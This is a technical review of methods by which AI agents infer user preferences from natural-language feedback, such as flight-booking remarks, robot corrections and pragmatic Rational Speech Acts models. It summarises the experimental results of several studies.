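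A more cautious agent allows for the possibility that the person spoke loosely or that it misread them. Suppose the statement is nine times as likely when it is true as when it is false. The prior odds were even, so the probability that price matters more becomes 0.9. The expected weight on price is then 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.63, and the expected weight on stops is about 0.37.

The statement also links the two weights. If the agent later learns that the price weight is only 0.2, its expected weight on stops falls to 0.1 under the strict reading and about 0.25 under the cautious one. An agent that keeps a separate distribution for each weight loses this link.

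Rankings only make sense if the features are on comparable scales. Suppose a traveller has weights of −0.5 per $100 and −1 per stop. The weight on stops is larger in magnitude, but if the day's fares differ by up to $400 and no flight has more than one stop, price can change a flight's score by 2 points and stops by only 1. When she says that price matters more, she is probably comparing these effects on the score rather than the weights. The agent should therefore rescale each feature to the range of options she usually faces before it applies the ranking, or it may update the weights in the wrong direction.

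### A comparison: "slower than that"

Someone who watches a robot arm and says "slower than that" means that a slower movement would have been better, but she doesn't say how much slower. A weighted sum handles this badly, because once the weight on speed becomes negative, the best movement is always the slowest one available. People who find the arm too fast rarely want it to nearly stop. The model needs a feature for the distance from her preferred speed, or a more flexible preference function.

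In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) trained two networks to turn robot movements and remarks into lists of numbers of the same length. They used pairs of movements, each with a sentence describing how the second differed from the first, such as "Move closer to the cube". After training, adding a remark's numbers to a movement's numbers gives roughly the numbers for a movement changed as the remark describes.

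When a person watches a movement and says "move farther from the stove", the method adds the two lists and treats the result as an imaginary movement that she prefers to the one she saw. It then trains the preference function on that preference with the Bradley–Terry model. It also learns from the remarks she could have made but didn't. The features don't need to be named in advance, but there is no way to read off how much the stove matters to her.

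In tests on new movements and sentences, the remark pointed in the right direction 84.9% of the time in one simulated setting and 82.9% in the other. The errors occurred even though the sentences were GPT-3.5 paraphrases of a prepared list and probably tidier than what people say to a robot.

The same work contains a good argument for keeping a preference function, which accumulates all the remarks. In one experiment the robot instead followed each remark on its own, choosing the movement that best matched the requested change. It improved over 15 rounds but did not reach the best movement. Yang and colleagues explain that each step ignored the earlier remarks, so the robot could go back and forth between movements that were good but not optimal.

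In their tests with people and a real robot, learning from remarks led to ratings 23.9% higher on average than learning from choices between pairs, and was 11.3% more time-efficient. People watched one movement at a time instead of two, so some of the time saved may come from the procedure rather than the information in the words. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, then had the robot choose which movement to show next by estimating how much it would learn from the reply. This raised ratings by a further 8.31% on average over showing movements at random.

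### A requirement: "never Delta"

Read literally, "never Delta" is a filter that removes every Delta flight. A mistaken filter is hard to discover because an agent that never offers Delta gives the traveller few chances to say she meant only the early departure.

Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, test a requirement before adopting it. Suppose someone rejects a film and says "I wanted something from the 90s". The system adds this as a proposal, then recommends films that satisfy it and all the requirements it has already adopted. If a reply contradicts any requirement under test, the system rejects the proposal. If none does after a fixed number of recommendations, the system adopts it. A reply such as "I wanted a comedy" adds another proposal but does not contradict the decade.

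If a wrong requirement leads to a contradiction with probability 0.3 in each test, it passes one test with probability 0.7 but five tests with probability only 0.17. Running more tests means the system makes more recommendations before it settles.

Li and colleagues ran the method 100 times on a simulated film-recommendation task. Its final recommendations succeeded in 90% of runs, compared with 23% for the best system that adopted every extracted requirement at once, working from the same parsed feedback. When the researchers replaced half the extracted requirements with wrong ones of the same type, such as a wrong decade, the success rates fell to 60% and 8%. Both approaches scored 99–100% on two guessing games where extraction was almost perfect, so the tests are worth running only when the parser makes mistakes.

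With every method limited to 20 recommendations, testing each proposal five times succeeded in 73% of runs, compared with at most 42% for language models given the same feedback in their prompts. With a limit of 60, the figures were 86% and 48%. Testing each proposal once succeeded in 65% of runs but took only 4.4 rounds of feedback on average, so a real user might well prefer it.

These users were simulated, their requirements never changed, and the correct requirements were always among the candidates. The method also depends on detecting contradictions. In a version that searched for requirements blindly, replacing the rule-based detector with a language model cut the share of runs with at least one successful recommendation from 57% to 21%.

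Testing can also miss a requirement that is too narrow. If the traveller says she likes JetBlue and the agent proposes the rule "only JetBlue", she may accept every JetBlue flight it offers. The agent then adopts the rule and discovers the mistake only when she needs a route that JetBlue doesn't fly. The proof that named requirements speed up the search assumes that such harmless-looking rules do not occur.

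Identifying the requirements does not ensure that the plan meets them. On 50 trip-planning requests, the method identified every requirement in 84% of cases with one language model and 86% with another. The finished plans passed every check in 16% of cases with the first model and 90% with the second, because the first, weaker model could not build a plan around what the system had learned.

### Keeping the remark out of the posterior

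An agent can also use a remark to decide what to show next and learn only from the person's choice. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) describes a system, CUPID, that does this to help people pick a language model. CUPID shows answers from two models at a time and updates its probabilities based on which one the user chooses. If the user adds a remark such as "I need a cheap model", a separate language model marks each candidate 1 if it fits and 0 if it doesn't, and those marked 1 get a bonus when CUPID selects the next pair.

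The bonus is 1.3 times the standard deviation of the candidates' current scores. It can change the order of candidates with close scores but cannot move one that is far behind ahead of the others. In the paper's illustration, a request moves o4-mini above GPT-5, but GPT-5 nano stays below GPT-5 because nano had poor results in earlier rounds.

Here the user's remarks steer the search, but only her choices count as evidence about her preferences. If the parser misreads a remark, she sees a less useful pair, but the error doesn't enter the posterior. The drawback is that the bonus lasts for only one round, so a user who wants a cheap model has to say so again unless her choices reveal it.

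Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated users, five from each of four types, who chose among 25 models. The system found a suitable model every time, with or without remarks. It needed an average of 1.9 rounds across the four types with remarks and 2.8 without. For one type, remarks did not reduce the number of rounds and raised the average cost from $0.022 to $0.070.

They also tried six language models as the parser. Only three consistently followed the instructions and the user's remark, yet the system picked a suitable model with all six. This fits the idea that a bounded bonus makes parsing errors harmless, but choices alone were also enough in these tests, so parsing errors could have done little harm anyway. A study with 51 people compared the whole system with a rival, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the remarks.

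### Where the reading goes wrong

Tone is a poor measure of how strong a preference is. In the game of coloured shapes, "Top left would have been better" and "Keep it up excellent" both scored +17 for tone, although the first is a mild correction and the second is high praise. If tone determined the size of the weights, a traveller who calls everything terrible would end up with large weights on everything.

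In 2024, Peng and colleagues avoided this problem by using language only to identify which features mattered. They gave GPT-4 real descriptions from the flight task of Lin and colleagues, and it marked each of the eight features 1 if it mattered and 0 if it didn't. They learned the direction and strength of each preference from comparisons between flights and between individual features of flights. Over 20 sets of preferences, this method needed fewer comparisons than learning from choices between flights alone. One description read "i want the longest stop and the fewest number of stops". A parser that relied on what travellers usually want could easily assume that this person preferred a short stop, but it would still mark the right features.

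A remark's scope is often unclear too. "No stopovers" may be a lasting preference, or it may apply only to this trip because the traveller is bringing a small child. If half of such remarks apply to one trip only, the agent should use the full −0.74 for this booking but move its general estimate only half as far, to −0.37. It would then expect her to pay $74 to avoid a stop next time, instead of $148. None of the systems above infers a remark's scope from its wording. The learners in the game of coloured shapes keep every remark for good, CUPID applies each one for a single round, and Li and colleagues assume that requirements hold for a whole session. When people left a feature out of an explanation, Peng and colleagues treated it as irrelevant only to that choice, because that was more cautious.

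Systems that learn from examples have trouble with negation. The neural network of Sumers and colleagues handled praise, criticism and positive descriptions, but it failed on negative descriptions because teachers rarely used them. "I don't mind stopovers" is harder still, because it contains a negation and a word for something most people dislike, yet means that the weight is close to zero. An agent that reads it as −0.5 would pay $87 extra for a direct flight to avoid a stopover the user doesn't mind.

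A single message can also contain opposite judgements. *From Words To Rewards* (Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi, 2026) gives the example "the start is good, but the end is bad", which one sentiment score cannot represent. In the paper's method, a language model first classifies a comment as an evaluation of what the agent did or a suggestion of something else, since "to the left of the lamp is good" could be either. The model then labels individual locations on a grid as good or bad. In a test with 26 people, agents had to find a hidden path. After four comments, the agent using this method came closer to the path than agents that learned from overall sentiment or from choices between paths.

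That result held when the participants had instructions on how to phrase their comments. Without instructions, some people referred to things the agent had no information about, such as the star at the end of the path. The participants in the sentiment group gave only an overall verdict, such as "It is terrible", so the experiment shows the value of detailed comments at least as much as that of a better parser.

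The regression handles contradictions badly. Suppose a teacher makes a remark about blue squares that scores +13 and later one that scores −13. The expected weight returns to 0, which seems reasonable, but the standard deviation falls to 0.5, from 0.7 after the first remark. The learner is now more confident in its estimate, which is that the teacher doesn't care about blue squares. This happens because the formula treats the two remarks as noisy measurements of one fixed quantity. A sensible listener would suspect a change of mind, a difference in context or a misreading, and would become less certain. An agent can also become less certain if it estimates the noise from how well the remarks agree, instead of fixing it in advance.

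Parsing errors do the most damage when the agent treats the parser's output as what the person said. If a parser reverses one ranking in ten, the remark "price matters more than stops" should multiply the odds that price matters more to the traveller by at most nine, even if she never misspeaks. If she makes the remark three times and the agent multiplies the odds by nine each time, they rise by a factor of 729. But a parser that misread her sentence once will probably misread it the same way again, so the agent should count three identical remarks as little more than one.

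## Inferring preferences from the speaker's choice of words

The traveller asked for "the JetBlue flight" when she could have said "the expensive flight". An agent that interprets her request literally ignores this choice. To learn from it, the agent needs a speaker model, which is an assumed account of how a person with given weights chooses what to say. The agent can then infer which weights would have made her likely to choose those words. Linguists call this pragmatic inference.

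### Rational Speech Acts

The studies that apply this idea to preferences build on Rational Speech Acts, a mathematical model of how a listener gets more from a sentence than its literal meaning. Frank and Goodman used it in 2012 to model how people refer to objects. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) explains it with a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker wants to single out one of them and can say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle". Suppose she says "blue".

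A literal listener uses only the meanings of the words. "Blue" is true of the blue square and the blue circle, so this listener assigns each a probability of 1/2.

The speaker chooses her word with the literal listener in mind. The probability that she says u when the truth is w is

P(u | w) ∝ e^(β × U(u, w))

where ∝ means "is proportional to", U measures how useful the words are, and β sets how reliably she picks the most useful ones. In the basic version, U is the logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would give to the truth. With β = 1, she then uses each word in proportion to how well it would guide the literal listener. If she means the blue circle, "circle" identifies it with certainty and "blue" with probability 1/2, so she says "blue" one time in three. If she means the blue square, "blue" and "square" work equally well, so she says "blue" half the time.

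A pragmatic listener applies Bayes' rule to this speaker. She says "blue" with probability 1/2 if she means the square and 1/3 if she means the circle, so the listener gives the blue square a probability of 0.6. With a more careful speaker (β = 3), this probability rises to 0.82. The listener favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have used the better word available to her. In the same way, "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed.

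This speaker only wants the listener to pick the right object. If a traveller has only this aim, "the JetBlue flight" and "the expensive flight" work equally well, so the listener learns nothing about her preferences from her choice between them. Lin and colleagues therefore model a speaker who may also want to tell the listener what she values.

### Pointing at a flight and describing a preference

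In their model, a traveller's words may point to the best flight on offer or describe her weights:

P(words) = α × P(words to point to her best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words as a description of her weights)

The number α, which Lin and colleagues call the speaker's "nearsightedness", ranges from 0 to 1. A speaker with α = 1 cares only about today's booking, while one with α = 0 describes her preferences without regard to the flights on the screen.

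To illustrate the formula, suppose "JetBlue" and "expensive" are the only features, and each weight can be −1, 0 or 1, with all nine combinations equally likely. One of the two flights has both features and the other has neither. The traveller always wants the flight with the higher score and picks at random if the scores tie. The agent hears "JetBlue".

When she is pointing to the flight with both features, she says "JetBlue" or "expensive" with equal probability. She uses different words to point to the other flight. When she is describing, she says "JetBlue" with a probability given by the logistic function of the JetBlue weight minus the expensive weight. The last column of the table averages the two probabilities of "JetBlue", since α = 0.5.

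| JetBlue weight | Expensive weight | Wants the flight with both | Says "JetBlue" when pointing | Says "JetBlue" when describing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.616 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.565 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.384 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.375 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.366 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.185 |
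| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.134 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 |

Suppose first that the agent sees only that she chose the flight with both features. The "wants" column adds up to 4.5, and the three rows with a JetBlue weight of 1 account for 2.5 of it. The probability that she likes JetBlue therefore rises from 0.33 to 2.5/4.5, or 0.56. The probability that she likes expensive flights also rises to 0.56, because the choice gives the agent no way to tell the features apart.

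Suppose the agent hears the word instead. The last column adds up to 3.375. The rows where she likes JetBlue contribute 1.681 of this, which gives a probability of 0.50, and the rows where she likes expensive flights contribute 1.069, which gives 0.32. The agent now has a much better basis for tomorrow's booking, because it infers that she probably likes JetBlue and can conclude almost nothing about whether she likes high fares.

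Hearing "JetBlue" leaves the agent less sure that she likes JetBlue than seeing her choice did, because the formula adds the probabilities of her words under the two explanations. After one remark, the posterior is a weighted average of the posteriors that pointing and describing would give separately. Pointing alone would give 0.56 for both features, while describing alone would give 0.47 for JetBlue and 0.20 for expensive. A single remark can't make the agent surer of anything than the more certain of these two posteriors would.

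If she also clicks on the flight, the agent knows her choice for certain and can multiply the two kinds of evidence. It averages her chance of saying "JetBlue" when pointing to the flight (0.5) with the probability in the "describing" column, then multiplies that average by the probability that she wants the flight. This gives 0.65 for JetBlue and 0.46 for expensive. Lin and colleagues suggest collecting clicks alongside sentences where the interface allows it.

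### The FlightPref game

To test the model on real sentences, Lin and colleagues paired online workers to play a booking game called FlightPref, which researchers later adapted to test language models. One player, the customer, received random weights on eight features and had to act as if they were her own preferences. In each round, both players saw three flights. In the first round, the customer described the one she wanted. In later rounds, the other player, the assistant, could either guess or ask her for another description. A correct guess earned 25 points, asking lost 20 and a wrong guess lost 100, so the customer had a reason to give descriptions that would also help the assistant in later rounds.

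The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games. Some, such as "i like the flight that is $64", referred only to the option. Others, such as "anything but american", were closer to a description of the speaker's preferences, and "one stop that is short" was a bit of both.

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a separate neural network for each of the two parts of the formula. One estimates which flight a sentence refers to, and the other estimates how likely someone with given weights is to describe those weights with that sentence. A speaker model also needs a list of things the person could have said instead. For this list, the researchers used the short sentences without digits from their training data.

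Held-out accuracy is the percentage of 1,000 randomly generated sets of three flights for which the learned weights and the true weights give the same best flight. Guessing would score 33%.

| What the agent learns from | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|
| The flight that the words refer to (α = 1) | 52.8% |
| The words as a description (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Whichever of the two works better in that round, chosen by an oracle | 62.9% |

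An agent that knew three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others would score 60.2%, so the combined model learns roughly the equivalent of nearly three weights. This result may somewhat overstate how much the model learns, because the researchers evaluated it on the 91 highest-scoring games, in which the players had communicated best.

The clearest evidence for modelling the speaker comes from Lin and colleagues' comparison of the full model with two versions that predicted the weights directly from the words. These versions did not calculate how likely a speaker with those weights would be to choose those words over others, and they scored 53.6% and 52.7%, 5 to 6 points below the full model.

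Adding the choice of flight to the description improved accuracy by only 1.3 points. One reason is the fixed α, which gives the two readings the same prior weight for every sentence. "If i had a choice, i would never fly with delta and american!" reveals a lot about the speaker's weights, and learning from the description that contained it was 52 points more accurate than learning from the flight alone. For "the cheaper the better", learning from the flight was 37 points more accurate. The oracle's 62.9% shows what the agent could gain by knowing which reading to use, but the oracle needs the true weights to choose. The agent has only the sentence, which may fit both readings, as "the cheap jetblue flight" does.

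The network that identifies the flight the customer means is also right only 74% of the time, so about a quarter of the time the agent learns from a flight she didn't want. When the researchers skipped those rounds, the combined model's lead over descriptions alone after six utterances grew from 2 points to 6. They needed an oracle to identify those rounds, but the agent would get the same information if the customer clicked on the flight she wanted.

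The games were also short, with at most six utterances each. Customers tended to mention their strongest preferences, so their words were most useful early on. In later rounds they often repeated the same features, while their choices kept providing evidence about all eight. The combined model's advantage over descriptions alone therefore generally grew with the number of utterances, but it was statistically significant only from the fifth. An assistant that someone uses for years would probably gain more from the choices than these averages suggest.

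### How far ahead the speaker is thinking

In the flight model, the designer picks the value of α. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) instead derives the balance from the situation. It assumes that a helpful speaker chooses the words that will earn the listener the most reward over a horizon of H decisions, starting with the current one. A traveller who will be there to approve every booking has a horizon of 1, while one who is about to hand over a year of travel has a long horizon.

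The usefulness of an utterance is then

U = (1/H) × U_now + (1 − 1/H) × U_later

U_now is the reward the listener can expect from the options in front of it, and U_later is the average reward it can expect from options nobody has seen yet.

The setting is a game about picking mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of the points for its colour (green 2, red 0, blue −2) and its texture (spotted 1, solid 0, striped −1). Each patch contains three of the nine combinations of colour and texture, and the listener picks one. Suppose the first patch has a spotted green mushroom (3 points), a striped green one (1 point) and a solid blue one (−2 points).

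If the speaker says "take the spotted green mushroom", the listener earns 3 points. This instruction helps in later patches only when they contain the same kind of mushroom, which happens one time in three. Otherwise the listener picks at random. Across all later patches, it averages 0.75 points per patch. If the speaker says "green is worth 2", the listener picks one of the two green mushrooms and earns about 2 points. It then looks for something green in every later patch and averages about 1.28 points per patch.

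For a single patch, the instruction scores 3 points and the description 2. Over four patches, the instruction averages 1.31 points and the description 1.46. An instruction therefore suits an agent under close supervision, because someone will be there to give the next one. An agent that has to act alone needs information it can apply to new options.

In simulations across all 84 possible patches, instructions gave the best possible average score, 1.75 points, at a horizon of 1. Descriptions came close, because one feature is often enough to identify the best of three mushrooms. With more mushrooms in each patch, instructions became more useful relative to descriptions at short horizons.

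Dividing by H makes this speaker resemble the one in Lin and colleagues' flight model, with 1/H in place of α. But that model averages the probabilities of two kinds of utterance, whereas this speaker averages two kinds of usefulness, so a sentence that is fairly good for both purposes gets full credit for both. This may better explain "the cheap jetblue flight", which a traveller could choose because it gets her the right ticket today and gives the agent information it can use tomorrow.

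A pragmatic listener works backwards through this speaker model. If it doesn't know the horizon, it can treat H as another unknown and infer it along with the weights:

P(weights | words) ∝ P(weights) × Σ P(H) × P(words | weights, options, H)

The sum runs over the possible horizons. Speakers with short horizons favour instructions, so the listener treats an instruction as evidence of a short horizon and generalises from it cautiously, while a description is evidence of a long horizon. The listener can therefore judge how widely to apply a remark by whether it is an instruction or a description, which was not possible with the literal updates.

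### Testing the horizon with people

Participants in the experiment played mushroom guides who advised tourists. Each tourist would visit the patch on the screen and then zero, one or three unknown patches, so the horizon was 1, 2 or 4 patches. Participants chose what to say from menus of nine instructions and 16 descriptions. After removing people who failed attention or comprehension checks, the researchers had 2,772 utterances from 99 participants.

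People mostly gave instructions when the tourist had one patch to visit and mostly gave descriptions when there were more. All but six used both. Sumers and colleagues gave the utterances to different artificial listeners and calculated how many points each listener would earn in an average new patch, where picking at random earns 0. They also let each listener learn from experience over 25 further choices and measured its regret, the points it lost compared with always taking the best mushroom.

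| Listener | Points per new patch | Regret after 25 choices |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a horizon of 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A listener that inferred the speaker's horizon did better on both measures than one that assumed a horizon, though the lead over an assumed horizon of 4 was small. It also earned 0.01 points more per patch than a listener that knew the true horizon. This can happen because people didn't follow the theory exactly, and the horizon that best explained someone's words sometimes differed from the one the researchers had set. Knowing the true horizon still gave the lowest regret, which Sumers and colleagues think is due to the uncertainty that remains when a listener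 has to infer it.

Nearly all the benefit came from instructions. Compared with the literal listener, the listener that inferred the horizon scored 0.42 points more per patch on the 1,203 instructions and 0.07 less on the 1,569 descriptions. The literal listener is a weak baseline on instructions, because it can't use "take the spotted green mushroom" in a patch without one. It also keeps following an old instruction after experience suggests that another mushroom is better. This lost it points over time, because 57% of instructions named a mushroom that was not the best of all nine kinds.

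The loss on descriptions comes from a mistake in the speaker model, which assumes that speakers care only about the listener's reward and will exaggerate if that helps, for example by saying that spots are worth 2 to make sure the listener takes the spotted mushroom. When told that spots are worth 1, the pragmatic listener therefore infers that the true value could well be 2. But participants almost always told the truth, so it would have done better by taking their statements literally. Sumers and colleagues suggest adding a preference for truthful statements to the model. Until then, an agent could reasonably use pragmatic inference for instructions and read descriptions literally.

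The speaker model also lets the listener learn from what the speaker leaves out. If the speaker says "green is worth 2", the listener infers that no texture is likely to be worth 2 or −2, because a speaker who knew of such a strong effect might have mentioned it instead. This is a weaker inference than that of Peng and colleagues, who treat an unmentioned feature as having played no part in the choice. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) takes another approach, for robots that learn weights from a person's teaching. When the teaching leaves some features underspecified, the robot corrects its posterior to account for this and asks about those features. It would make sense for a travel agent to ask about arrival times if the traveller has never mentioned them, because she may not care about them or may never have had to choose a flight that landed at midnight.

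### When the person isn't teaching

These inferences depend on the person choosing words in roughly the way the speaker model assumes. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies what happens when that kind of assumption is wrong. It covers robots that learn by watching people act, but the problem also applies to language.

Suppose a robot knows that it may travel on pavement and wants to find out whether it may also cross the grass. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that grass is allowed, then sees a woman take the pavement. If the robot assumes she is just walking somewhere, it expects her to take the pavement half the time when grass is allowed and every time when it isn't, so its probability that grass is allowed falls to 1/3. If it assumes she is teaching it, it expects her to walk on the grass if grass is allowed, to show that it is. It therefore concludes that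 grass is forbidden, which the evidence doesn't justify if she was only walking somewhere.

Milli and Dragan prove that this error is never less costly than the opposite one. They compare a literal robot, which assumes that people are simply acting, with a pedagogic robot, which assumes that they are teaching. The result holds for any task in which the robot and the person share the same payoff:

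teacher with pedagogic robot ≥ teacher with literal robot ≥ non-teacher with literal robot ≥ non-teacher with pedagogic robot

By definition, the pedagogic robot gives the best possible response to a teacher, so a literal robot can't do better with her. A teacher, also by definition, adapts her behaviour to help the literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as someone who isn't teaching. The literal robot is defined as giving the best possible response to someone who isn't teaching, so a pedagogic robot can't do better with that person. A literal robot with a teacher therefore does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a non-teacher.

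A pedagogic robot with a teacher is the best pair of all, so the proof doesn't show that robots should always be literal. Whether a literal or a pedagogic robot is the better choice depends on how often people teach in the way the pedagogic robot expects. To find out, Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved across grids of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants played only for themselves, while others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robots had to work out which colours were safe.

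As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were playing for themselves than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. But when people were teaching, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot, though not significantly. The model of teaching fit better than the model of ordinary play for only 70.0% of the teachers, so some of them may not have taught much. In simulations of such a mixed group, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This drop does not explain the whole result, so people must have departed from the model in other ways too.

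The flight example can go wrong in the same way. Suppose the traveller says "the JetBlue one" only because the logo caught her eye, so her wording is no evidence of her preferences about fares. An agent that assumes she is describing her preferences gives a probability of 0.20 to her liking expensive flights and 0.47 to her disliking them. If it had known that she was only identifying the flight, it would have given a probability of 0.56 to her liking them.

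Sumers and colleagues designed the inferred horizon to reduce this risk. In their earlier simulations, in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), a listener that assumed too long a horizon did worse than a literal one when the speaker was thinking only about the current patch. Inferring the horizon avoided this. With real people, even the listeners that assumed a fixed horizon beat the literal listener on average. This result is more favourable to pragmatic inference than that of the grid experiment, but the participants could only choose from menus, and the instructions had explained the difference between telling a tourist what to take and teaching them.

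Milli and Dragan show that a model can predict people's behaviour better and still identify their preferences less well. In their example, one kind of person is twice as common in the data as the other, but the robot's prior treats both as equally common. The better model predicts each kind's behaviour exactly, but the worse model identifies preferences more accurately because it happens to lean towards the more common kind when the evidence is ambiguous, which partly cancels the error in the prior. A designer who trains a speaker model to predict sentences should therefore also check the weights that the agent infers with it.

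### From menus to free text

In the mushroom experiment, the listener could calculate the probability of each utterance because it knew all 25 possibilities, but a real traveller can say anything. *QuickLAP*, which learns a robot's weights from physical corrections and remarks, calls it "not feasible" to model how people produce free-form utterances from their preferences, and uses a language model for that step.

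This approach assumes that a person watches what the robot does, compares it with what she wants, and says something to correct the difference. The robot therefore has to infer how her preference weights differ from its current ones. A language model is given her words, the robot's current weights and a description of the scene. It estimates how each weight should change and outputs its confidence. The update treats each estimate as a noisy measurement, with more noise when the confidence is low.

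Suppose the language model's estimate would lower a weight by 0.8. If that estimate is as uncertain as the robot's prior, and there is no other evidence, the weight falls by 0.4. If the estimate's variance is nine times that of the prior, the weight falls by only 0.08. "Stay away from cones" would produce a fairly certain estimate for cones, while "Stay away!", said as the car passes a cone and a puddle, would produce a less certain one for both cones and puddles, so the person's physical correction would count for more.

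In simulated driving and a robot manipulation task, this reduced the error in the learned weights by more than 70%, compared with learning from corrections alone or using rules of thumb to combine them with remarks. Participants in two user studies also found the system easier to understand and preferred its behaviour. These results are good evidence for combining words with actions. But they don't show whether the language model accounts for what the person could have said instead, and the designers can't inspect the model's assumptions about speakers as they can inspect α or H.

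Another option is to keep the structure of Rational Speech Acts and ask a language model for the probabilities. *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models* (2025) tests this on conversations about prices, where people may name a figure for effect instead of accuracy. The researchers gave a language model the true price and the speaker's aim, and asked how likely the speaker was to say a given sentence. When they put these answers into the three-layer model, the resulting interpretations matched people's much better than the language model's direct answers did.

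The match was better still when the language model supplied only the prior probabilities and the researchers' own speaker model supplied the rest. The language model's estimates of what people would say may therefore be less realistic than its estimates of what is generally true. An agent that infers preferences would need estimates of what people would say. In the flight task, it would need an estimate for each of the 390,625 candidate sets of weights for every remark, so it would have to work with a sample of the sets.

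Researchers could also train language models to do this reasoning themselves. *PragReST* (2026) trains a model to consider what a speaker could have said instead, using problems and judgements generated by the model rather than human labels. The paper starts from the premise that language models still struggle with pragmatic inference, but the studies it cites as evidence are from 2023 to 2025, so newer models may already be better.

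Free text also makes the horizon harder to judge, because people don't label their remarks as instructions or descriptions. *TellOnce* (2026), a study of assistants that should need correcting only once, includes this problem in its tests. Its simulated users have lasting preferences, with conditions and exceptions, and the assistant sees only the feedback they send. If a traveller in one of the tasks expresses a preference, the simulation doesn't automatically treat it as the user's own. For example, if a secretary asks for a direct flight for a colleague who hates stopovers, an agent that changed her weights because of that request would start paying extra for direct flights on her own trips.

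## Keeping the person's statements as text for a language model

An agent that keeps the secretary's request exactly as she typed it can wait until it has a decision to make before working out whose preference the request expresses. The next time she books a flight for herself, a language model can read the old request, see that it was her colleague who hated stopovers, and ignore it. A system that stores preferences as weights has to interpret each remark when it arrives, because it keeps only the change in the weights.

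### From a remark to a decision

The agent records what the person says. When it has to choose something for her, it copies some of the record and the available options into the language model's context, the text the model reads before it answers. The model then picks an option or scores each one. The model's parameters don't change, so everything it learns about this person comes from the context. Researchers call this in-context learning.

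The simplest record is the full conversation. It loses nothing, but it grows with every booking, and the remarks relevant to today's choice end up among hundreds of irrelevant ones. The agent can instead have the model write a short profile, such as "Prefers direct flights but will accept a stop to save money. Likes JetBlue", and revise it after each conversation. The traveller can read and correct this profile, but it leaves out details. If she said she would accept a stop to save $300, for example, the profile above omits the amount. Xu and colleagues describe a method called RLPF that improves such summaries using feedback on how useful they are for a later task.

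An agent can also store each remark separately and retrieve only those that seem relevant to the current request. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025) tests whether models follow preferences that came up earlier in a conversation. It gives the example of a user who says "I don't like jazz" and later asks for travel recommendations in New Orleans. The request doesn't mention music, so a search for remarks about travel could easily miss the one about jazz. The agent would then recommend a jazz club even though it had stored that remark.

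When the language model scores the options, it replaces the preference function. The agent can ask the model how likely the person is to say yes to an option, or read the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" as the next word. Neither method provides a formula showing how the fare or the airline affects the score.

### What the words preserve

An agent that keeps statements as text would serve the traveller who asked for "the quiet hotel" better than one with no feature for noise. It still has her words, so if a later listing mentions a nightclub on the ground floor, the model can connect that to her request for quiet, even if no one has defined a feature for nightclubs.

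A text profile also keeps conditions and exceptions. "A window seat, but only on long flights" required an extra weight in a weighted sum, but in a text profile it is only a longer sentence. People readily state such conditions. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) recorded one participant who would accept stealing bread from a large company to feed a family, but not to get back at the company. Another wanted to allow underscores in email addresses but not plus signs.

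Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, asked 21 people what they counted as respectful behaviour in a simulated agent that picks apples near other agents' orchards. Together, the participants used 12 features. One person used a single feature, three used seven, and only one pair used exactly the same set. Most of them combined their features through conditions and priorities instead of adding them up. It would have been hard to write in advance a fixed list of features that suited everyone, and a plain weighted sum would have misrepresented most of them.

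### Letting the model conduct the interview

People often leave out what an agent needs to know, so Li and colleagues had GPT-4 ask for it. The model interviewed each participant and then predicted their answers to new questions, using the transcript as its only record of their preferences. It asked open questions or yes-or-no questions, or invented examples for the participant to judge, such as an article they might want to read. For comparison, some other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences, and others labelled existing articles.

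The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic. The topics were which articles a person would read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. After five minutes of answering questions, writing or labelling, each participant judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 estimated the probability that they had said yes to each one.

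The interviews led to better predictions than people's own paragraphs in six of ten settings, and in seven of ten when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions beat the paragraphs on all three subjects, although the test on stealing bread was too small to establish significance. People generally found the interviews no more demanding than writing a paragraph. These results modestly support collecting a text record by interview rather than by asking for a paragraph, but they don't show whether text is a better record than weights.

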